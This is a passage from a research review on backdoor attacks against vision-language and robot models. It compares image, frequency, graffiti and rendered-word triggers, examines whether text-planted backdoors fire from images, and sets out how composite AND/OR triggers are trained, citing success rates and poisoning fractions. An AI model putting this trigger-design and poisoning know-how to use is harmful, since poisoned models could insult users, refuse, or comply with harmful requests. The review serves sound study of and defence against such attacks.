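A trigger in a real photo will rarely appear at the same place and size each time. Whether this matters depends on the training data. *BackdoorVLM* put its noise patch at random positions throughout and still got refusals on 99.0% of inputs at a 5% poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues trained one model with insets always in the top left corner and another with insets at random positions. The plain inset succeeded on 92.00% of inputs in the fixed position and 90.33% in random positions. The faint noise succeeded on 86.00% and 85.67%, respectively.

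Those figures show that a model can learn a trigger that moves, but not whether a backdoor learned in one corner still works elsewhere. Lin and colleagues came closer to testing this with two simple image transformations. Mirroring moves a mark to the opposite corner, and ShrinkPad shrinks the image and fills the border, which changes the position and size of everything in it.

| Trigger | Unaltered image | After ShrinkPad | After mirroring |
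|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixed patch | 99.83% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plain inset picture | 100% | 99.17% | 98.67% |
| Faint optimised noise | 93.5% | 86.83% | 85.67% |

The conventional patch stopped working entirely, while the inset worked almost as well as before. Mirroring both moves and reverses a patch, so the mirroring results alone don't show which change disabled the backdoor. But ShrinkPad also disabled it, without reversing the patch. A model that has learned to describe any picture inset in a photo can apparently still do so when that picture moves or shrinks slightly.

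Lin and colleagues found that faint noise of this kind was sensitive to image transformations, so they optimised it to work on transformed copies as well. This step accounts for some of the noise's resilience, and the figures in the table may not hold for noise made without it.

Size had a larger effect than position. On a square image 224 pixels wide, an inset 64 pixels wide takes up about 8% of the area and one 32 pixels wide about 2%. With the smaller insets, the success rate on Flickr8k fell from 92.00% to 72.33% for the plain picture, from 87.67% to 67.67% for the optimised patch and from 86.00% to 55.00% for the stronger noise. The smaller insets came from a different image collection, but LLaVA passed the similarity test on 91.33% of them when they were the only input, so they were not harder to describe.

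### Marks in the frequency spectrum

Attackers can also hide a trigger by changing an image's frequency spectrum instead of drawing on it. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The phases hold most of the information about a scene's layout.

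Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, leave the phases of a photo unchanged and mix in amplitudes from a second picture. In the frequency bands they select, the new amplitude is

A(new) = (1 − α) A(photo) + α A(second picture)

where α sets the strength of the trigger. Their default is 0.15. For InstructBLIP, one of the three models they attacked, an α of 0.05 gave an ASR of 31.6%, the default gave 84.4% and 0.25 gave 94.0%. The stronger the mark, the more visible the change. On a standard measure of image similarity where 1 means identical, marked photos scored 0.90 at the default setting and 0.86 at 0.25.

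The backdoor inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible caption or answer. For Flickr8k captions, it succeeded on 99.6% of marked images for BLIP-2, 99.8% for InstructBLIP and 98.4% for a version of LLaVA. For captions of COCO photos, which are more varied, the rates for the three models, in the same order, were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%. On the VQAv2 question-answering test, they were 99.6%, 92.4% and 79.6%.

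These numbers do not show that a frequency mark is easier to learn than *BackdoorVLM*'s patch or stripes. Prodhan and colleagues poisoned 40% of the training pairs, compared with 1% in *BackdoorVLM*, and assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. They also trained only the projector and used different models.

In Prodhan and colleagues' comparison for BLIP-2, a conventional patch reached 99.9% on Flickr8k and a blended picture reached 100%, so FreqDoor's frequency mark was not the most reliable trigger. It did preserve more of the caption than the blended picture. They removed the inserted text from FreqDoor's outputs and measured caption quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference captions. BLEU fell from 0.342 on clean images to 0.309 on marked ones. With the blended picture, it fell from 0.326 to 0.078, which suggests that the blend interfered with the description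 of the scene.

Frequency marks are sensitive to ordinary image processing. The table gives the ASR on Flickr8k before processing, after Gaussian blur, and after JPEG compression, which discards some frequency information to make files smaller.

| Model | Unaltered | JPEG compression | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

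Blur almost completely disabled the backdoor on LLaVA, and the reason is unclear. In a separate test, Prodhan and colleagues restricted the mark to one part of the spectrum at a time. Low frequencies alone gave an ASR between 50.4% and 56.0% on the three models, while middle or high frequencies gave at most 4.0%. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, so a backdoor that depends on low ones should survive it fairly well, as it mostly did on InstructBLIP. Given this difference, robustness results for one model should not be assumed to hold for another.

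### Graffiti in street scenes

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, used graffiti as a trigger, which would not look out of place on a building the way a patch of noise would. They used an image generator to paint it onto walls in photos from vehicle cameras, varying the style and location so that the model had to respond to graffiti in general. They attacked two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, and poisoned 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training data.

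The paper reports an average ASR of 86.67% for the smaller model and 90.00% for the larger. Those averages are for graffiti combined with a second trigger, a question translated from English into another language such as Chinese. A separate test with graffiti as the only trigger gave much lower rates:

| Trigger and model | 2.5% poisoning | 5% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only, smaller model | 10% | 15% | 65% | 30.00% |
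| Graffiti only, larger model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 11.67% |
| Graffiti and translation, smaller model | 75% | 85% | 100% | 86.67% |
| Graffiti and translation, larger model | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90.00% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the larger model produced the attacker's output on 5% of inputs with graffiti and 6.15% of clean inputs, so it had not learned the trigger. The only graffiti-only result that suggests a usable backdoor is the smaller model's 65% success rate at 10% poisoning. Every success rate is a multiple of five percentage points, which would fit a test with as few as 20 triggered inputs. In a test that small, one more success would raise the rate by five points, so small differences between results mean little.

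Wang and colleagues argue that DriveVLM's frozen CLIP encoder is robust to local changes in texture. They give a similar reason for the weak results of a conventional patch, which averaged 28.33% on the smaller model and 36.67% on the larger. A frozen encoder alone doesn't explain these results, since *BackdoorVLM*'s LLaVA also had one and learned a noise patch almost perfectly at 5% poisoning. DriveVLM's size and camera setup could also matter. Its language models have 235 million and 769 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in LLaVA, and it has to combine views from six cameras, where a painted wall may fill only a small part of one view.

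This experiment prompted the image generator with a description of a style, such as "urban graffiti art". Graffiti often contains lettering, but no particular word served as the trigger, so the experiment did not test rendered words.

### Rendered words

Results for other visual triggers give conflicting evidence about how well a word on a sign would work. A word can be as small as the noise patch, which LLaVA failed to learn from 200 examples. But the encoder already recognises words, as it does inset pictures, so the model might need fewer examples to connect a word with a new behaviour. Neither comparison gives a success rate for words. The inset experiments taught a rule about describing pictures, used different scoring and training data from the patch experiments, and had insets that showed objects, not text.

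An experiment with rendered words would also have to establish what the model had learned. If every poisoned image contains "BadMagic" in white type on a black bar, the model might respond to the bar, to any white type, or to that word. A high ASR on images that match the training design would not show which, but two further sets of images would help. If the model has learned the word, a different word on the same bar should leave its behaviour unchanged, and "BadMagic" in an unfamiliar typeface without the bar should still trigger the backdoor.

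The size of the lettering matters during training as well as testing. If the model shrinks the training images until the word is unreadable, the backdoor may come to depend on the resulting smudge instead of the word. Some robustness tests would also need adjustment. Mirroring hardly affected the inset pictures, but it reverses letters, so if a text trigger fails after mirroring, the cause could be the reversed letters rather than the word's new position.

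The table summarises the evidence for each encoding when it is the only trigger.

| Encoding | Legible to people? | Needs word reading? | Known sensitivity to position or resizing | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered word or phrase | Yes, if large and clear enough | Yes, if the backdoor depends on the word and not its appearance | Unknown for backdoors; models misread very small text | A limited search found no study |
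| Small noise patch | Visible, no text | No | Learnable at random positions; a conventional fixed patch fell to 0% after ShrinkPad or mirroring | *BackdoorVLM*: 0.0% on LLaVA at about 1% poisoning, 99.0% at about 5% (refusals) |
| Optimised patch | Visible, no text | No | Weaker at 32 pixels than at 64 | Lin and colleagues: 87.67% on LLaVA |
| Faint optimised noise | Barely visible, no text | No | Small losses after ShrinkPad or mirroring if optimised for them; much weaker at 32 pixels | Lin and colleagues: 86.00% on LLaVA |
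| Blended picture | Faintly visible, no text | No | Not measured | *BackdoorVLM*: 97.3% on LLaVA, 64.3% on Qwen (refusals) |
| Wave pattern | Faint stripes, no text | No | Not measured | *BackdoorVLM*: 0.0% on LLaVA at about 1% poisoning, 98.8% at about 5% (refusals) |
| Whole image | Visible, replaces the photo | No | Not measured | *BackdoorVLM*: 99.9% on LLaVA, 94.9% on Qwen (refusals) |
| Frequency-domain mark | Barely visible, no text | No | Position and resizing not measured; sensitive to compression and blur | Prodhan and colleagues: 54.5% to 99.8% on captions, with 40% of training pairs poisoned |
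| Inset picture that carries the target caption | Visible as a picture | No | Little change with position; weaker at 32 pixels | Lin and colleagues: 92.00% on LLaVA, against 43.33% for an unpoisoned model |
| Graffiti | Visible, no fixed word | No | Style and place varied in training; effect of each not measured | Wang and colleagues: averages of 30.00% and 11.67% |

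## Does a backdoor taught with typed text also fire from an image?

Typed triggers are the easiest to plant. In *BackdoorVLM*'s tests, they worked almost perfectly on both models at a 1% poisoning rate, while most image triggers did not. So it matters whether an image can also trigger the backdoor in a model poisoned only with typed text.

A backdoor taught with typed text could fire from an image in two ways. Someone might put the trigger phrase on a sign or in a screenshot, and the model might react as if a user had typed it. Or someone with a copy of the model might run a long numerical search for pixel changes that make the backdoor fire, and the resulting picture need not contain any legible word.

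A limited search found no test of whether a backdoor taught with text alone fires when the trigger phrase is drawn in an image. For adjusted pictures, there is an argument, a proof and a set of experiments, nearly all from *Under the Skin* by Wang and colleagues.

### The argument from a shared embedding space

The argument relies on the fact that LLaVA and similar models combine image tokens and word tokens in a single sequence. Wang and colleagues start from a model that outputs "Stupid" whenever the prompt contains "OpenAI". The language model receives "OpenAI" as a vector v, not as letters. If an image token equaled v, the language model would receive the same vector.

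Their hypothesis is that this is enough. For a combined sequence h₁, …, hₙ, the backdoor fires if

hᵢ = v for some i,

whether position i belongs to the prompt or the picture. What the vector encodes matters, and where it sits matters much less.

The paper's evidence for this is that the trigger works anywhere in a prompt. But for three of the four triggers, the training examples had the trigger at random places in the prompt, so the models had been taught that its position there doesn't matter. No training example had the trigger's vector among image tokens.

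Lyu offers some evidence that a trigger's surroundings matter little. His backdoored model still produced the attacker's text when given only the 1% of image tokens that contained the patch. But the model had learned that trigger from images, so the experiment did not test whether a trigger learned from one kind of input works in another.

### What the existence proof assumes

From the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues derive a proof that a working image exists. Let E be the vision encoder and P the projector, so that an image x produces the tokens P(E(x)). Take the trigger's vector v and run both components backwards:

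x* = E⁻¹(P⁻¹(v))

Passing the image x* through E and then P gives P(E(x*)) = v. The sequence then contains v, so under the hypothesis the backdoor fires and the image works exactly as well as the typed word.

The proof is valid if the encoder and projector can both be inverted, but real ones can't be. In the 7B version of LLaVA with the Vicuna language model, the encoder describes each square with 1,024 numbers, which the projector turns into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The projector's possible outputs therefore lie on a surface with at most 1,024 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and there is no reason for a word's vector to lie exactly on it. Pixel values must also be between 0 and 255, which further limits the vectors an image can produce.

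The proof allows for "pseudo-inverses", which return the best available approximation when no exact inverse exists. P(E(x*)) then only approximates v, perhaps poorly, and the hypothesis covers only exact matches. Wang and colleagues accept that inversion is usually impractical and use a numerical search instead. Their proof shows that a working image would exist in an idealised model, but not whether one exists for any real model.

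### How close image tokens come to word vectors

Researchers have measured the distance between image tokens and word vectors in unpoisoned models. They mostly use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) sampled 10,000 image tokens from each of three LLaVA-type models and found that their similarities to the vectors of typed tokens clustered near zero. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that even the closest word to each image token usually had a similarity of only about 0.1. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found that image and text vectors also differed substantially in length, even after the projector, in every model it analysed. An exact match would need the same direction and length, so an ordinary photo is very unlikely to produce v by accident.

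Still, the word vectors nearest to an image's tokens can preserve much of the image's content, even when they are far from those tokens. *BASIC* (2025) replaced the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with the nearest word vectors from the model's vocabulary and asked the model to describe the picture. In the published examples, the descriptions were less detailed but largely right.

The representations of typed and drawn words also seem to become more similar deeper in the language model. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with the vectors a language model computes for words in sentences. For images of rendered text, the best matches were the words in the image. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* similarly found that, at the language model's output, image tokens often corresponded to words that fit their part of the picture.

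This is the best reason to expect that a drawn trigger might work, but it applies only if fine-tuning on typed examples ties the backdoor to one of these later representations rather than to the vector that enters the language model. Nobody appears to have checked which happens, and it may vary between models.

Overall similarity scores can't show whether a backdoor taught with typed text also fires from an image. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that image and text tokens stay in separate regions inside the language model. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the image tokens in 13 models with random vectors of the same length, which removed all information about the picture, and four standard similarity measures hardly changed. A high score can therefore come from the way the language model processes any vector. This is a less likely explanation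 for the LatentLens result, because random vectors would be unlikely to match the particular word in the image, but that result comes from models without a backdoor.

On this evidence, it seems plausible that a backdoor taught with typed text would sometimes fire when the trigger is written in an image, but less likely that it would fire as reliably as it does from typed text. Anyone who already has text-poisoned models would need only new images to test this directly.

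### Placing the trigger's vector among the image tokens

Wang and colleagues made 208 such models, 16 from each of 13 open models in the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. Each set of 16 covered every combination of four behaviours and four typed triggers. The behaviours were a fixed refusal, an insult ("You are stupid!"), compliance with harmful requests, and labelling every film review as negative. The triggers were "BadMagic", "OpenAI", a combination of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024", and the phrase "Discussing 2024", which always came at the start of the prompt.

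Each training set had 200 clean prompts and the same 200 prompts with the trigger, so half of the examples were poisoned. Training used no images and did not change the vision encoder. In tests without an image, the typed triggers produced refusals at least 96.5% of the time on all 13 models.

Most of the experiments then skipped the picture-making step. They gave the model an ordinary image, let the encoder and projector turn it into image tokens, and overwrote some of those tokens, usually 10%, with the trigger's vectors. This shows what would happen if an image could produce those vectors, but it doesn't show whether an image can produce them.

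With a plain black image and "BadMagic" as the trigger for refusals, the attack success rate rose on all 13 models, and by more than 50 percentage points on eight of them. It rose from 2.0% to 97.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 5.0% to 100% on Gemma-3-4B, but only from 3.5% to 4.0% on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B.

A second test used photos from the COCO collection with the prompt "Describe the image." To compare models, Wang and colleagues calculate a relative improvement. When the trigger in the image tokens raises the ASR, this is

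(image ASR − clean ASR) / (text ASR − clean ASR),

where the clean ASR is the rate with no trigger anywhere. A score of 0 means that the vectors had no effect, and 1 means that they worked as well as the typed trigger. If they lower the ASR, the change is divided by the clean ASR instead.

For example, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B with the "OpenAI" refusal backdoor refused to describe 28.5% of photos with no trigger, 100% with the typed trigger and 86.5% with the trigger's vectors among the image tokens:

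(0.865 − 0.285) / (1.000 − 0.285) = 0.580 / 0.715 ≈ 0.81

The vectors therefore had about four-fifths of the effect of typing the word. With both triggers present, the model refused every time, so the interaction score is 1.000 − 1.000 − 0.865 + 0.285 = −0.58. The score is negative, as for an OR rule, although this model was never trained on one.

The measure can mislead when the typed trigger is weak. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues report that moving a backdoor to the image improved Gemma-3-4B's ASR by up to 330%. This most likely refers to the "OpenAI" insult backdoor, where the typed trigger worked on only 18.5% of COCO photos. Replacing 40% of the image tokens worked on 61.5%, which is 3.3 times as high. The ratio is large more because the typed trigger usually failed on this new kind of prompt than because the image route is especially strong.

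### How often the vectors worked

Wang and colleagues left 26 of the 208 models out of the COCO analysis because those models gave empty or non-English answers or showed the backdoor behaviour on every input. Their detailed COCO results cover the 104 combinations in which the backdoor behaviour is a refusal or an insult. In 18 of these there is nothing to measure, because 13 models showed the behaviour on every unmarked photo, three never showed it even with the typed trigger, and two have missing values. The table counts the other 86, with 10% of the image tokens replaced.

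| Typed trigger | Place in the training prompts | Models counted | ASR rose by at least 50 points | ASR did not rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | Random | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| "OpenAI" | Random | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | Random | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| "Discussing 2024" | Always at the start | 23 | 4 | 13 |

The vectors had a large effect in 32 of 86 cases and no effect or the opposite effect in 20. Wang and colleagues describe the relative improvement on COCO as consistently positive, which overstates it.

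The results across the rows are a problem for the hypothesis. If position hardly mattered, "Discussing 2024", which had always come first in the prompt, should have transferred about as well as the other triggers, but it transferred worst. Position may not be the only reason, because "Discussing 2024" is a phrase and its vectors may have to stay next to each other and in order. The combined trigger, which also has several words but came at random places, transferred better than "Discussing 2024" and worse than the single words, so both explanations could be partly right.

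The hypothesis requires v to appear only once, so tests with a single copy of the trigger match it more closely. On COCO photos, one copy of "BadMagic" among the image tokens raised Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate from 0% to 99.0%. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B reached 56.0% with one copy and 99.5% with five.

LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B refused every time a user typed "BadMagic", but placing up to 20 copies of the trigger among the image tokens changed its refusal rate by at most half a percentage point. Even replacing 40% of the image tokens raised the rate by only 37.5 points. For this model, the vector's origin matters, or at least its position in the sequence does.

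More copies of the trigger usually made the backdoor fire more often. One exception was the "BadMagic" insult backdoor on InternVL-3-1B, which fired on 68.5% of photos when 10% of the tokens were replaced but on only 4.5% when 30% were.

Some of the models also rarely or never fired when the trigger was in both the text and the image, although a real OR backdoor would. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B refused every time a user typed "Discussing 2024", but only 3.0% of the time when the image tokens also contained the trigger. Gemma-3-4B produced an insult on 100% of photos when the user typed the same phrase, and on none when the trigger was in both places. Overwriting the image tokens can evidently disrupt a typed trigger, perhaps because the damaged picture changes how the model treats the whole input.

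That possibility also affects the positive results. A model with a tenth of its image tokens overwritten might refuse to describe the photo for reasons unrelated to the trigger, especially if fine-tuning has made it quick to refuse. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the "BadMagic" backdoor, for example, refused 82.0% of untouched photos. The clean ASR corrects for refusals of ordinary photos but not for refusals of damaged ones. Overwriting the same tokens with the vectors of an unrelated word would correct for the latter, as would a run on the unpoisoned model, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

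### The result for Llama-3.2

A fourteenth model, Llama-3.2-11B, handles images differently. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models such as LLaVA and Gemma 3, whose projector maps image features into the language model's embedding space, from models such as Flamingo, which connect image features to the language model through cross-attention. Llama-3.2 also uses cross-attention. Separate layers, with their own weights, feed information from the image vectors into the word vectors, so the image vectors never become part of the word sequence.

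The hypothesis does not cover such models, and the results are consistent with that. On COCO photos, the trigger's vectors produced no refusals or insults in any of the eight combinations, even when they replaced 90% of the image vectors. With plain black images, the ASR rose or fell by at most 3.5 points.

A simple explanation is that the fine-tuning taught the language model to react to v as one of the words in its sequence. In Llama-3.2, a v placed in the image stream instead passes through the cross-attention layers. These layers learned to use the encoder's output and were never trained to treat v as the word "BadMagic".

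Four of those eight zeros are weak evidence, though, because the typed trigger also fired on few or no photos in those combinations (19.0%, 2.5%, 0% and 0%, against 71.5% to 100% in the other four). The comparison also rests on one model of one size, which differs from the other 13 in its training as well as its design. The search for working pixels did not include Llama-3.2, so an image optimised for its cross-attention layers might still set off the backdoor. A drawn word might too, since models with cross-attention can also read text in images. The result is a reason to study cross-attention as a protection, but it can't establish that the design provides one.

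### Searching for pixels that work

Only one of the reported experiments measured how often an actual image could be made to fire the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested eight of their poisoned models on 100 COCO photos each. Their search changes the pixels in small steps to make the image tokens resemble the trigger's vectors. It checks the model's answer after each step and stops when the backdoor behaviour appears or after 500 steps.

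The baseline is a more general search that doesn't use the known trigger and works backwards from the model's answer through the entire model. Each step takes about 233 trillion arithmetic operations for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, compared with 11 trillion for the search that involves only the encoder and projector.

The table sets the number of photos on which each search succeeded beside the ASR from placing the vectors directly among the image tokens.

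| Model | Behaviour and typed trigger | Vectors placed directly | Search towards the trigger | General search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100% | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| InternVL-3-1B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 68.5% | 48 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| InternVL-3-2B | Refusal, "Discussing 2024" | 89.5% | 83 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
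| InternVL-3-8B | Refusal, combined trigger | 65.0% | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | Insult, "BadMagic" | 79.0% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | Refusal, "OpenAI" | 83.0% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The search towards the trigger found at least one working image for five of the eight models, and the general search did so for three. On two of those five, the search towards the trigger succeeded on only 4 photos in 100. Success was also easier on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, because it refused to describe 16.0% of COCO photos without any trigger.

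In the Gemma and LLaVA-Mistral rows, the language model reacted every time to the trigger's vectors in the image tokens, but the search almost never found pixels that had the same effect. The existence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the encoder can be inverted. A longer or better search might still find such pixels, since failing within 500 steps doesn't prove that no such image exists.

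It is less certain how visible the changes are. In the published example for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, the search towards the trigger changed the image almost imperceptibly, while the general search changed it more obviously. Wang and colleagues say they picked this case because the contrast was unusually clear, and that the visual difference was typically slight.

Even a successful search does not prove that the backdoor caused the behaviour. The search stops when the right answer appears, whether or not any image token is close to v. Attackers can also optimise images to make models without a backdoor produce text they otherwise wouldn't. The general search optimises images in this way without using the trigger, and it succeeded on all 100 photos for one model and on more photos than the targeted search for another. Running both searches on unpoisoned versions of the models would show how much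 the backdoor contributes.

### AnyDoor: an image that prepares the model for a typed trigger

AnyDoor, introduced by Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, creates a backdoor with an optimised image pattern, without poisoning the training data or changing the weights. The same pattern works on many different images, for example as a noisy frame around the picture or as patches in its four corners. With the pattern in place, the model should answer ordinary questions as before, but reply "I want to destroy the whole world together" when the question contains the word "SUDO".

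For a model M, an image V, a question Q, a pattern A and a typed trigger T, the two conditions are

M(A(V), Q) = M(V, Q) and M(A(V), T(Q)) = the attacker's sentence.

The search adjusts A over 40 or 80 pairs of images and questions to satisfy both conditions as far as possible, with equal weight on each. Lu and colleagues tested the result on 200 other pairs. On LLaVA-1.5 with VQAv2 questions, a frame six pixels wide computed from 40 pairs made the model give exactly the attacker's sentence on 89.5% of questions with "SUDO". The rate was only 3.0% for corner patches 32 pixels wide computed from the same number of pairs, and 87.5% for patches 48 pixels wide.

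The attack sets up the behaviour through the image because pixels offer far more room for manipulation than words do. It uses text to set the behaviour off because typing a word at the right moment is easier than getting a camera to see a particular picture. An attacker could stick the pattern on a robot's camera and speak to the robot later. To change the trigger word or the sentence, the attacker only has to compute a new pattern.

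In terms of the four cells, AnyDoor is close to an AND rule. The pattern alone is meant to have no effect, "SUDO" alone has no special effect on an unaltered model, and the two together produce the sentence. AnyDoor is therefore not an example of a typed backdoor carrying over to images. It also isn't a backdoor in the model by the definition used for poisoned models, because the hidden behaviour disappears when someone removes the pattern. AnyDoor does show that optimised pixels can make an unaltered model produce a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker, which makes the lack of runs on unpoisoned models a serious gap in the pixel search in *Under the Skin*.

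## How does an either-one trigger differ from a both-together trigger?

Some of the text-poisoned models in Wang and colleagues' *Under the Skin* also reacted to images, although their training data contained only typed triggers. An attacker who wants a dependable OR or AND backdoor can't rely on this side effect and has to use training examples that teach the rule.

### What the training examples must teach

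Let t be 1 if the prompt contains the text trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let i be the same for the image trigger. If 1 stands for the attacker's behaviour and 0 for a normal answer, the two rules are

OR(t, i) = t + i − t·i

AND(t, i) = t·i

Suppose the training data contains only clean examples and examples with both triggers. The output must then be 0 when t and i are both 0, and 1 when both are 1, but the data doesn't determine the output when the word or the image trigger appears alone. Four rules fit this data perfectly (text-only, image-only, AND and OR), and the model can learn whichever is easiest.

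Each further kind of example closes one gap:

| Examples with | Answer under OR | Answer under AND | Risk if the data has no such examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trigger | Normal | Normal | The behaviour may appear on ordinary inputs |
| Text trigger only | Attacker's | Normal | OR: the word may do nothing alone. AND: the word alone may be enough |
| Image trigger only | Attacker's | Normal | OR: the image may do nothing alone. AND: the image alone may be enough |
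| Both triggers | Attacker's | Attacker's | OR: the two may interfere. AND: the model never sees the behaviour |

If the training data for an OR rule has no examples with both triggers, it also fits the rule "one trigger, but not both". A model trained on it may then respond to each trigger alone but not to the two together. Some of the models in *Under the Skin* showed this kind of interference.

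To learn a both-together (AND) trigger, a model needs training examples that contain only one of the two triggers and keep the normal output. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trains an AND rule within text, where the input must start with "cf" and also exceed a certain length. Its training data includes inputs that meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither. The model tended to rely on "cf" and ignore the length, so the data also needed careful sampling around the length limit.

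Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count 2ⁿ − 2 kinds of negatives for n triggers, one for every combination that contains some of the triggers but not all. The number grows quickly, from two kinds for two triggers to six for three.

That count assumes that each trigger can occur in only one place. Huang and colleagues used two trigger words, one for the instruction and one for the text it referred to, but the backdoor also fired when both words were in the same part of the prompt. No training example had combined the words that way, so the researchers had to add negative examples with the trigger words in the wrong places. Their experiments with images didn't have this problem because the image trigger was a red patch, which can't appear in a typed prompt. A trigger word rendered in the image would bring back the problem, because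 a user can type a word that the attacker meant to appear only in the image.

### Dual-Key: a word and a patch

The both-together trigger for models that combine text and images goes back to *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues put the word "consider" at the start of the question and a small square patch in the middle of the photo. The model was supposed to answer "wallet" to any question when both were present.

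They argue for two triggers mainly because the backdoor is harder to discover. If a user's input resembles a single trigger by chance, the strange answer may reveal the backdoor. An input is much less likely to resemble both a text trigger and an image trigger by chance. Their example is a future software agent that buys and sells used cars. A fraudster who knows both triggers could exploit it, while ordinary customers would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

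The models they attacked process photos differently from LLaVA. A separate object detector, which the attacker can't change, picks out 36 regions of the photo, and the rest of the model receives only the detector's features for those regions. A plain coloured square may leave little trace in these features. Walmer and colleagues therefore optimised some patches to make the detector report a chosen object with a chosen attribute. The search minimises

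object error + 0.1 × attribute error,

summed over the regions that the detector reports. The most effective patch made the detector report purple flowers.

They poisoned 1% of the training data, split equally among three kinds of samples: those with both triggers and the answer "wallet", those with only the word and the correct answer, and those with only the patch and the correct answer. For comparison, they trained other models with 1% poisoned samples that all had both triggers. The table shows how often the models answered "wallet", averaged over eight models per row.

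| Patch | Single-trigger negatives | Both triggers | Word only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta | Yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Plain magenta | No | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised | Yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Optimised | No | 99.99% | 98.2% | 0.02% |

Without negative examples in training, the models learned to respond to the word and ignore the patch. If tested only on inputs with both triggers, these backdoors would have looked better than the ones trained with negative examples.

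The magenta patch shows why negative examples may not be enough. If the detector misses the patch, an example with both triggers is indistinguishable from one with the word alone, but the first is paired with "wallet" and the second with the correct answer. The model can't fit both, so the backdoor sometimes fails to fire with both triggers and sometimes fires on the word alone. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the magenta patch did even worse, firing 66.7% of the time with both triggers and 45.1% with the word alone. The optimised patch's rates were 91.1% and 1.3%.

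The word was also far easier to learn when it was the only trigger. Walmer and colleagues trained 120 models for each kind of single trigger. Word triggers worked on 100% of inputs, optimised patches on an average of 89.0%, and plain patches on 58.6%. They attribute the difference to signal clarity, since a word always reaches the model as the same token, while the detector can distort or miss a patch.

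### The same design in language models

Modern VLMs have no such detector, but a word was still an easier trigger than an image patch when Huang and colleagues tried a similar design on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-13B, which they fine-tuned to take images. Their triggers were the word "perhaps" in the question and a red patch in the centre of the image, one-sixteenth as wide as the image's shorter side. They added equal numbers of samples with both triggers, only the word, and only the patch.

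When samples with both triggers amounted to 10% of the original data, the attack succeeded on more than 92% of inputs for both models and both test sets, and a single trigger fired the backdoor less than 10% of the time. With fewer poisoned samples, the word alone sometimes fired it on more than 60% of inputs, while the rate for the patch alone stayed near 0% throughout. For LLaMA-7B on questions about photos, increasing the poisoned samples from 1% to 5% of the original data raised the success rate with both triggers from 88.97% to 95.70% and lowered the rate for the word alone from 21.88% to 6.00%.

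The proportion of negatives mattered too. In a text-only test on GPT-J-6B, one of the two trigger words alone fired the backdoor on 3.44% of inputs when each kind of negative was as common as the full trigger. With half as many negatives, the rate was 35.11%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn a word trigger more easily than a red square because only the word has a meaning. If so, a word rendered in the image might also be easier to learn than a patch, but their experiment did not test rendered words. *TrojanEdit* (2024) reports that image-editing models often rely on the visual trigger, so text isn't always the stronger one.

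### Partial triggers in robot models

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built AND triggers into models that control robot arms. These models take camera images, a written instruction and the arm's joint positions, and output movements. The first of three designs combines a small offset added to the joint positions with a checkerboard pattern of noise over the camera image, so neither trigger is text. Together they should produce a movement that makes the task fail.

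The attack poisons 20% of the training demonstrations. Each frame in these demonstrations has a 58% chance of getting both triggers and the failing movement, a 21% chance of getting only the joint offset, and a 21% chance of getting only the image noise. Frames with one trigger keep the correct movement. If all demonstrations are equally long, about 11.6% of all frames carry both triggers and 4.2% carry each trigger alone.

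Syeda and Elmahallawy tested SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, on 100 frames per task. They counted the backdoor as fired if the first predicted movement was close to the failing movement.

| Task | Both triggers | Partial trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cube sorting | 79% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 43% | 46% |

Part of the trigger therefore did not activate the backdoor in cube sorting, but in pick and place it worked as well as the whole trigger. The same method produced something close to an AND rule on only the first task.

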